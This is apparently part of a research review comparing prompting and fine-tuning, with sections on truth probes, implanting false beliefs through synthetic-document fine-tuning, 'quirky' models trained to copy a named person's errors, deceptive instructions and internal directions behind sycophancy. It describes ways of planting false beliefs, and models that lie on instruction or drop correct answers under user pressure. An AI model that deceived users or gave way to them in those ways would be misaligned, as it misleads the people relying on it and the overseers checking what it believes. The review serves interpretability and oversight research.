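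There is also some evidence that training on narrow data moves a model's hidden states in the same directions on many different inputs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies models that behave badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. The main directions in which hidden states changed on the training prompts were enough to reconstruct the changes on separate test prompts reasonably well. The researchers suggest that a model can't learn where the new behaviour should stop unless its training examples are varied enough. The finding concerns different prompts given to a tuned model, so it doesn't establish that models trained on different data share a direction.

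A closer test for truth would be to fine-tune a model on a supervisor's flawed labels and compare the resulting change with two prompt vectors, one from asking for the truth and one from asking what the supervisor would say. Where the truth and the supervisor's answer differ, the fine-tuned model should give the answer associated with the vector that the change resembles more.

### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

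Putting examples in a prompt can raise a model's accuracy as much as fine-tuning on them. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) tested whether the two methods also produce similar hidden states. They gave models multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, either with up to five worked examples in the prompt or after fine-tuning to a similar accuracy. At each layer, they clustered the last token's hidden states and checked what the members of each cluster had in common. They compared the clusters with known groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

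In the early layers, examples in the prompt made questions cluster by subject. For Llama-3-8B, the index rose from below 0.27 without examples to 0.82 with five. Fine-tuning had no such effect. In the later layers, fine-tuning made questions cluster by the letter of the answer, and examples in the prompt did so only in the larger model:

| Model | Match with answer letters, five examples | Match with answer letters, fine-tuned |
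|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Below 0.05 | About 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | Below 0.05 | About 0.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.35 to 0.40 | About 0.45 |

Doimo and colleagues conclude that the two methods solve the same task in different ways, but their effects on the later layers converge as models become more accurate. The evidence for this convergence comes mainly from one model, with weaker evidence from Llama-2-70B.

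The early-layer difference may come from repeated text in the prompts. The set that supplied the examples contains only five per subject. If the examples always matched the question's subject, every five-example chemistry prompt contained the same five chemistry questions, and the hidden states might have clustered because the prompts were nearly identical. The late-layer clusters are also hard to interpret as concepts. As the researchers point out, a model can represent the right answer clearly enough for a linear probe to detect it without forming a separate cluster for each answer letter. Sharper clusters may only mean that the fine-tuned model is more confident.

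### The size of a change and what changed

Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, made six "experts" from each of three base models, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They made one set by prompting and another by fine-tuning. The fine-tuned experts were 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than the prompted ones, as measured by CKA.

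This figure measures how much the experts in each set differ from one another. It doesn't compare the prompted social expert with the fine-tuned social expert, so it doesn't show whether the two methods changed the same thing. Suppose the prompted experts have an average CKA of 0.98 with one another and the fine-tuned experts have 0.90. The distances from a perfect score are 0.02 and 0.10, a ratio of five. The ratio would be the same whether fine-tuning made the same changes as prompting on a larger scale or made completely different ones.

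CKA may also understate the effect of prompting, because it ignores the constant shift that makes up much of that effect. How far fine-tuning moves hidden states also depends on the inputs. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it moved them about three to five times further on prompts related to the training data than on neutral ones.

Sourati and colleagues provide evidence that the size of the differences between fine-tuned models is separate from their content. They tested which expert's hidden states best predicted activity in each of several brain regions while people listened to or read text. The expert that matched a region's function tended to do best, such as the social expert in regions associated with social thinking. Models fine-tuned only on styles, including pirate English, differed from one another nearly four times as much as the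 experts did but showed no such match. Among the fine-tuned experts, larger differences went with worse matches to the brain.

The brain data also suggest that prompting and fine-tuning may have changed different things. The two methods matched the brain about equally well overall, but only prompting did better than chance for the spatial expert, while fine-tuning did better than prompting for the numerical expert. This may not reflect a difference between the methods themselves, because a prompt to focus on space and a training set about space may emphasise different parts of the subject.

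### Implanted facts

The most direct comparison of the methods on truth comes from attempts to make a model believe something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama-3.3-70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They used three methods:

- **Prompting:** They wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the most effective one.
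- **Editing:** They changed selected weights directly to replace one stored association with another.
- **Document fine-tuning:** They trained the model on 40,000 synthetic articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

Prompting and document fine-tuning both made the model use the claims in related tasks. For example, a model told that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would write the wrong temperature into code for a smart oven. Editing mostly did not have this effect.

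The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the claim. In one test, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models usually kept it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues infer that prompting hadn't changed the underlying belief. Alternatively, the prompted model may have been weighing one instruction against another in the same conversation, whereas the fine-tuned model had no competing text to set aside.

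An ordinary truth probe, trained on general-knowledge statements and applied to the implanted claims, didn't show this difference. After either prompting or fine-tuning, it mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. But the premise experiments by Schouten and colleagues suggest that a probe can also respond to what is true according to the prompt. In that case, the probe's output might reflect the text after prompting and stored knowledge after fine-tuning.

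In a stricter test, the researchers searched for any linear direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama-3.1-8B, each about a different subject, and left 20 other subjects unaltered. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested them on the remaining one. The probes recognised most implanted falsehoods, whichever method had implanted them. The exceptions were plausible claims about recent events implanted by document fine-tuning, which the probes could not distinguish from genuine knowledge.

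A probe can distinguish implanted claims from other statements even if the model believes them. One of the stricter probes responded partly to whether a statement seemed hypothetical and partly to how ordinary it was. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, so the probe may have been detecting those words. Including true implanted claims made it harder for the probe to rely on signs of artificial text, but it could still do so.

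The same fine-tuned model could treat a claim as true in one task and false in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find errors in a passage that stated it. Fine-tuning had changed how the model solved problems without removing its ability to recognize that the law was false.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

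In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combined the two methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing its fact. They then put a new fact in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. A response counted only if the model acted on the fact and didn't mention the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning.

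When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from, and only 9% of its answers to simple questions counted. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On some indirect questions, the fine-tuned model did nearly as well as one trained on documents about that fact, but it abandoned the fact more easily when challenged.

The researchers also converted hidden states into the words they pointed towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact in the tag. In the trained model, they were no more common for false facts than for true ones. The original model was processing answers written by the trained model, which it wouldn't have given itself, and this could partly explain its higher count. But the results were similar when the researchers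 measured only the hidden states from the prompt.

With ordinary prompting, the truth probe that Slocum and colleagues used mostly classified prompted falsehoods as true, while the word count suggests that the original Qwen model registered them as false. The models, prompts and kinds of fact also differed, so the disagreement may not come from the readout. Applying both readouts to the same model and the same false facts would help settle this.

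A further round of training rewarded the model for acting on the tagged fact without naming its source. The model's scores rose on several tests, and on some they almost matched those from document fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger caution that the reward was similar to their measure of belief, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how it represents the fact. The same problem affects any supervisor who trains a model on answers and then uses its answers to check what it believes.

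## Tests that set truth against what a person wants to hear

A person's opinion can influence a language model's answer in three ways. A user can state a belief in the conversation. A prompt can assign the model a role, such as a dishonest assistant or an agreeable friend. Or a supervisor can label the model's training data, so that the supervisor's opinions affect answers even when no prompt mentions them. Most experiments that set truth against opinion use a stated belief or an assigned role, which are much easier to arrange than training on a supervisor's labels. The closest approximation to a supervisor's influence is in models that learned to make one person's mistakes whenever that person's name appears.

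### Models that make Bob's mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make systematic errors when it names Bob. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with its own rule for Bob's errors. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. On geography questions, he takes a region's most populous city to be its capital. Fine-tuning eight base models on each set separately produced 96 "quirky" models.

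Some of the questions take the form "Does Bob think that this city is the capital?" A model that gives Bob's opinion answers such a question correctly, so the design tests whether a method finds the truth or a named person's opinion, and has little to do with dishonesty.

The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions, where the true answer matches the answer the model is about to give. The labels therefore can't determine which of the two a probe detects. The researchers then applied the probes to Bob's questions, where the two answers differ.

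They compared seven kinds of linear probe. Three read the hidden state at the end of the question: logistic regression, the mean difference, and linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the mean difference for noise. The other four used contrast pairs. Two of these were trained with labels (logistic regression and the mean difference again), and two were the label-free methods described earlier, CCS and its PCA version.

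Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the performance gap each method recovered, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, but used AUROC instead of accuracy. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's questions, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels for Bob's questions. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The same method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The other labelled probes recovered 60% to 72%, and CCS and PCA each recovered 54%.

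So the probes mostly followed the truth, even though the model's answers followed Bob. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's answers instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions, which they could identify without any data from Bob.

In the reverse test, probes trained to predict Bob's labels on Bob's questions also didn't switch to the model's answers when applied to Alice's. The models therefore seem to represent both the truth and Bob's rule whichever name appears, and the training labels determine which one a probe tracks.

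When the label-free methods were trained on all the questions, including Bob's, CCS fell from 54% to 15% and PCA from 54% to 36%. This may be because Bob's questions make other features prominent, such as the answer the model is about to give, although this training set also contained harder questions. In Mistral-7B, CCS also fell from 67% to about zero when the prompts used ten or more templates instead of one, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back up to 52%.

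Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had stopped tracking the truth, without any examples of Bob's errors. They recorded probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions and flagged questions with an unusual pattern of scores. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.94. The detector did noticeably worse on the three sets where the models' answers hardly differed between Alice and Bob, so it was responding at least partly to the errors and not only to the name.

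These results are encouraging, but the fine-tuning gave the probes an advantage. Half of the training examples had correct labels, which taught the model to compute the truth on these tasks and to keep it separate from Bob's rule. A real supervisor who makes mistakes doesn't provide a separate set of correct labels or a name that marks which labels are wrong. Training only on that supervisor's labels would do less to teach a model to keep the true answer separate from the supervisor's.

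### Instructions to deceive

An instruction to deceive changes the model's role without changing its weights. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares truthful and deceptive prompts in seven models. These are the accuracies for simple affirmative statements:

| Model | Truthful prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% |
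| Gemma-2-2B | 95% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% |

An accuracy of 10% is almost as informative about truth as 90%, because reversing every verdict would give 90%. Llama-3.1-8B therefore tracked the opposite of the truth. An accuracy near 50% gives almost no information about which statements are true. Gemma-2-2B stayed between 49% and 57% on all seven datasets, as it would if it gave nearly every statement the same verdict. Mistral mostly continued to track the truth on these statements. So the same kind of instruction can make a model track the truth, its opposite, or something unrelated to it.

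These scores don't show whether a model still represents the truth, but probes give some evidence that it can. In the truthfulness spectrum experiments described earlier, ordinary truth probes dropped almost to chance after an instruction to be dishonest, whereas probes trained on statements that followed such an instruction worked. So an instruction to deceive can make an existing probe fail without removing the information from the model.

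Mallen and colleagues' probes transferred much better from prompts naming Alice to prompts naming Bob. Those prompts differed only in the name, and the models had been fine-tuned on both. An instruction to deceive changes the prompt more and may give the model an unfamiliar task, so a probe trained on ordinary statements can fail for more reasons.

### Four directions called sycophancy

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as an answer change caused by the user's stated belief, so agreement that would have happened anyway doesn't count. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes echoing a user's false claim from praising the user, which can happen whether or not the claim is right.

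Four studies from 2026 looked for a direction related to sycophancy, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One reports that truth and deference are largely separate, while another reports that sycophancy and lying share the same machinery. But the researchers built their directions from different contrasts:

| Study | Examples compared | What the direction could track |
|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues | The model gave up a right answer, or kept it | Giving way |
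| Pandey | The user proposed a wrong answer, or a right one | Whether the user's claim is false |
| Buchan | The model disagreed with the user, or agreed | Disagreement in general |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | The model gave up a right answer, or kept it, on the same question | Giving way |

To resist a user's false claim, a model has to detect that the claim is false and let this outweigh the user's opinion. Studies could therefore find very different directions for detecting the error and for giving way to the user, and all be correct.

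### Giving way under pressure

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B the questions from TruthfulQA, then challenged each answer with a reply such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". Gemma gave up 41% of its right answers and Llama 52%. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to distinguish dialogues in which the model gave way from those in which it didn't. Steering the heads with the most accurate probes against giving way cut the rates to 34% for Gemma and 25% for Llama. Steering the same heads in random directions gave rates of 45% and 43%.

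In Gemma, Genadi and colleagues compared these deference directions with truth directions found by an earlier method. Steering towards truth made both the first and second answers more accurate but didn't change the share of right answers that the model gave up. Steering against deference reduced that share. The two sets of directions had a mean cosine similarity of −0.22 and shared about a third of their top 32 heads. The researchers conclude that accuracy and resistance to deference overlap partly but are largely separable.

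The probe's positive end means giving way, so a small negative cosine means that giving way points slightly away from truth, which makes the negative sign less surprising. The size of the cosine is hard to interpret because the truth directions came from single questions and the deference directions came from whole dialogues.

The unchanged rate could also hide a small effect. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly, then gives up 20 of those answers, or 40%. Steering towards truth might help it keep two of those 20 and answer five more questions correctly, though it would hold the new answers only weakly. If it gives up four of the five, it now gives up 22 out of 55, which is still 40%. Comparing only the questions it got right in both conditions would avoid this problem.

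Another difficulty is that the example dialogues include the model's reply, which often begins with an apology when the model defers. The best probe on whole hidden states reached 99.6% accuracy. If those states covered the start of the reply, the probe may have detected an apology instead of an internal decision to defer.

### Detecting that the user is wrong

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, a user says "I believe the answer is" followed by a right or wrong answer, and asks "Am I correct?". In the factual prompts, the model has to judge whether a statement containing a right or wrong answer is true. For each kind of prompt, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong answers.

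The two rankings shared 40% to 87% of their top heads, far more than expected by chance. The heads that both tasks used tended to write in similar directions, with average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 across six models. A third ranking, from prompts that told the model to lie or to answer honestly, shared 25% to 74% of its top heads with the sycophancy ranking.

Both main contrasts compare false claims with true ones, so the overlap is good evidence that a model uses some of the same heads to detect an error whether or not a user endorses it. It doesn't show that the model uses those heads to decide to defer to the user.

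The shared direction might also represent a plan to answer "no" instead of an error, since "no" and "false" are the right answers to the two prompts when the claim is wrong. Pandey's data offer some evidence against this. For claims with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the direction that separated agreement from disagreement was almost perpendicular to the factual one, with cosines below 0.14.

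Qwen3-8B provides stronger evidence. It agreed with every wrong claim in the test set, and its accuracy on true-or-false questions was 50%, so its answers gave no sign that it could distinguish true statements from false ones. Yet a probe trained to tell wrong user claims from right ones also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. A scoring problem could explain both the complete agreement and the 50% accuracy, but the probe would still have found information that the recorded answers didn't contain.

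Pandey also set the output of the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B. This raised the model's agreement with wrong claims from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy on true-or-false questions (69% to 70%). So Gemma uses these heads to avoid agreeing with a user's wrong claim, but doesn't need them to judge a plain statement. A model's answers to two prompts about the same fact can evidently depend on different parts of the model.

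The effect isn't consistent across models. Zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B *lowered* agreement by 61 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no more effect than doing the same to random heads. Removing the sycophancy direction from the hidden states had a more reliable effect in large models, and raised agreement in Gemma-2-27B from 10.5% to 100%. This would make sense if the direction represents that the user is wrong, since removing it would leave the model with less information that leads it to disagree.

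Training changed behaviour much more than it changed these signals. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with 39% of wrong claims, while Llama-3.3-70B, a later version with new post-training, agreed with 3.5%, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Pandey also trained two smaller models to prefer replies that corrected the user. Agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but the AUROC of probes transferred from user claims to plain statements changed by at most 0.026.

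The failed transfer to sycophantic lying in the truthfulness spectrum experiments seems to contradict this. Pandey explains this by saying that fully trained probes pick up details of one task, while mean differences capture what the tasks share. However, the appendix describes the successful probe as an ordinary logistic regression on the full hidden state, which is the type of probe that should fail under this explanation. A simpler explanation is that the two datasets test different things. In the spectrum data, the user agrees with the model's final answer in every example, and the label depends on whether the model changed its answer. In Pandey's data, the label depends on whether the user is right.

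### Readable apart but steered together

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations, such as a user saying that cats are better than dogs, or that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees with both is following the user, but it may have a stable opinion if it agrees with only one. Llama usually agreed with both sides on seven topics, six of them matters of taste. On established facts, such as the shape of the Earth, it agreed with the true claim and almost never with the false one.

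Buchan then steered the model along a direction computed as the average hidden state before disagreement minus the average before agreement. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics started at 93% and fell by 89% of its original value. Agreement with correct facts started at 96% and fell by 14%. Steering reduced deference, but it also made the model less likely to agree with correct facts, such as that the Earth is round.

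The hidden states before deferential agreement and before factual agreement varied along different dimensions. The two subspaces scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same examples. But the steering vector lay about equally in both subspaces. Buchan concludes that the model distinguishes deference from factual agreement, and that researchers can read this distinction but can't exploit it with this vector.

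The evidence for two kinds of agreement is weak because the topics differ. Hidden states for pets and seasons would probably differ from those for vaccines and the Moon landing even if the model agreed for the same reason. Random splits mix the topics, so the resulting groups should look more alike.

Buchan computed the vector from agreement and disagreement in general, so its effect on both kinds of agreement is also unsurprising. A vector computed from sycophantic agreement minus factual agreement would better test whether the two can be steered separately. The different sizes of the drops don't require separate mechanisms either. A model can agree almost every time whether it favors agreement by a small or a large margin, and the same steering would have more effect when the margin is small.

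The prompt also pressured Llama to agree by telling it to act as a friend having a casual conversation. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% with a neutral prompt, and to 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. Most of this deference came from the assigned role or the way the prompt asked for an opinion. These results can't show how the model would treat a false factual claim from a user.

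### Whether a better probe steers better

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) returned to factual questions and tested eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. After each right answer, the user expressed doubt, cited an authority, became upset or mentioned what other people thought. The researchers compared hidden states before replies that abandoned the right answer with those before replies to the same question that kept it. Using the same question prevents a probe from succeeding just by detecting hard questions, and reading the hidden state before the reply prevents it from relying on an apology.

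They set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 in advance. No model below 7 billion parameters reached it, and all three larger ones did. The researchers then removed the direction at every layer of three models and measured how often each gave up a right answer for a wrong one:

| Model | Probe AUROC | Rate before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
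| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the best direction had a clear effect, and Aamir and Bin Adil take this as a sign that probe quality predicts causal effect. Three models are too few to establish this. The intervals for the two Qwen models overlap heavily, and Llama differs from the best model in family as well as probe quality. Qwen2.5-14B also passed the threshold, but the researchers didn't run the test on it, which would have added a fourth point.

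They also searched individual attention heads and didn't reproduce the strong signals Genadi and colleagues had found. The two studies used different dialogues and read the hidden states at different points, so neither result refutes the other. Some of the head-level signal in the new study came from the wording of the challenge. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of heads in the first layer seemed to predict whether the model would give way, although that layer has barely begun to process the prompt. The two examples compared for each question always contained different kinds of pressure, so the heads could predict the outcome partly from the user's words.

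This study has no truth probe, so it measures deference but not how deference relates to truth. It does show that larger models respond to doubt more selectively. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave up 31% of its right answers and corrected 8% of its wrong ones, while Qwen2.5-14B gave up 15% and corrected 23%. A tendency to agree would not by itself explain why the 14B model changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but lower confidence in its wrong answers might.

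### The user's claim as evidence

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models change their answers to agree with users largely because they treat a claim in the prompt as evidence. Someone who thinks a battle took place in 1815 may reasonably become less sure after a friend says 1814. On this account, sycophancy is a failure to judge how strong the user's claim is as evidence.

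The researchers tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took exam questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often if the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer.

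Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But they gave way about as often when only an independent grader would see their reply as when the user would see it. This is evidence against a calculated attempt to please the user, though a habit of agreement learned in post-training could persist when the user can't see the answer.

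Models that were less likely to adopt a user's answer were also less likely to adopt an answer from a reliable source. On a mix of questions that the models had first answered correctly or incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the reliable source's answer 27% of the time. The figures for Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates.

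To test whether deference to users and use of evidence rely on the same weights, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, about one in ten million. They chose weights whose removal should make sycophantic replies less likely. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, even though the selection used no such corrections. General abilities stayed almost the same. Repeating the selection with only reliable sources recovered about a third of the weights, whereas repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples recovered 70% to 85%. Deference to users and use of evidence therefore overlap only partly inside these models.

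The title of Pandey's paper suggests the opposite account, in which the model's own view stays the same and only its answer changes. The existing probe results fit both accounts. Suppose a model gives true claims a log-odds of +1 and false claims −1, or probabilities of 73% and 27%. If it treats the user's support as evidence worth +2, the log-odds become +3 and +1, or 95% and 73%. The model now rates the false claims as probably true, but still ranks every true claim above every false one. A probe that read these estimates perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 both with and without the user's support. A high AUROC therefore shows that the model still distinguishes the user's true claims from false ones, but not that it rates the false ones as probably false.

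The probe's cut-off between true and false could help separate the accounts. A researcher could set it using plain statements, then check whether false claims cross it after the user endorses them. If the endorsement changes the model's estimate of whether a claim is true, false claims should cross the cut-off when the model agrees with the user. If it changes only the model's answer, they should stay on the false side. The cut-off could also move for unrelated reasons when the prompt changes, so the researcher would need prompts that mention the same answer without endorsing it. Shapira and colleagues measured answers and their log-odds, but those measurements alone can't settle the question.

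The evidence account applies much better to users than to people who order a lie or supervisors whose judgments were trained into the model. An order to lie gives a model no reason to think the facts are different, and a supervisor from training may add nothing to the prompt for the model to weigh. The supervisor's mistakes can still influence the model's weights. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students copied some of their supervisors' errors. A method that recovers the truth after a user's challenge might therefore fail on a model that learned from mistaken labels. Researchers could test this by training a quirky model on Bob's labels alone, without his name or any correct labels from Alice, and checking whether probes still find the truth where Bob is wrong.
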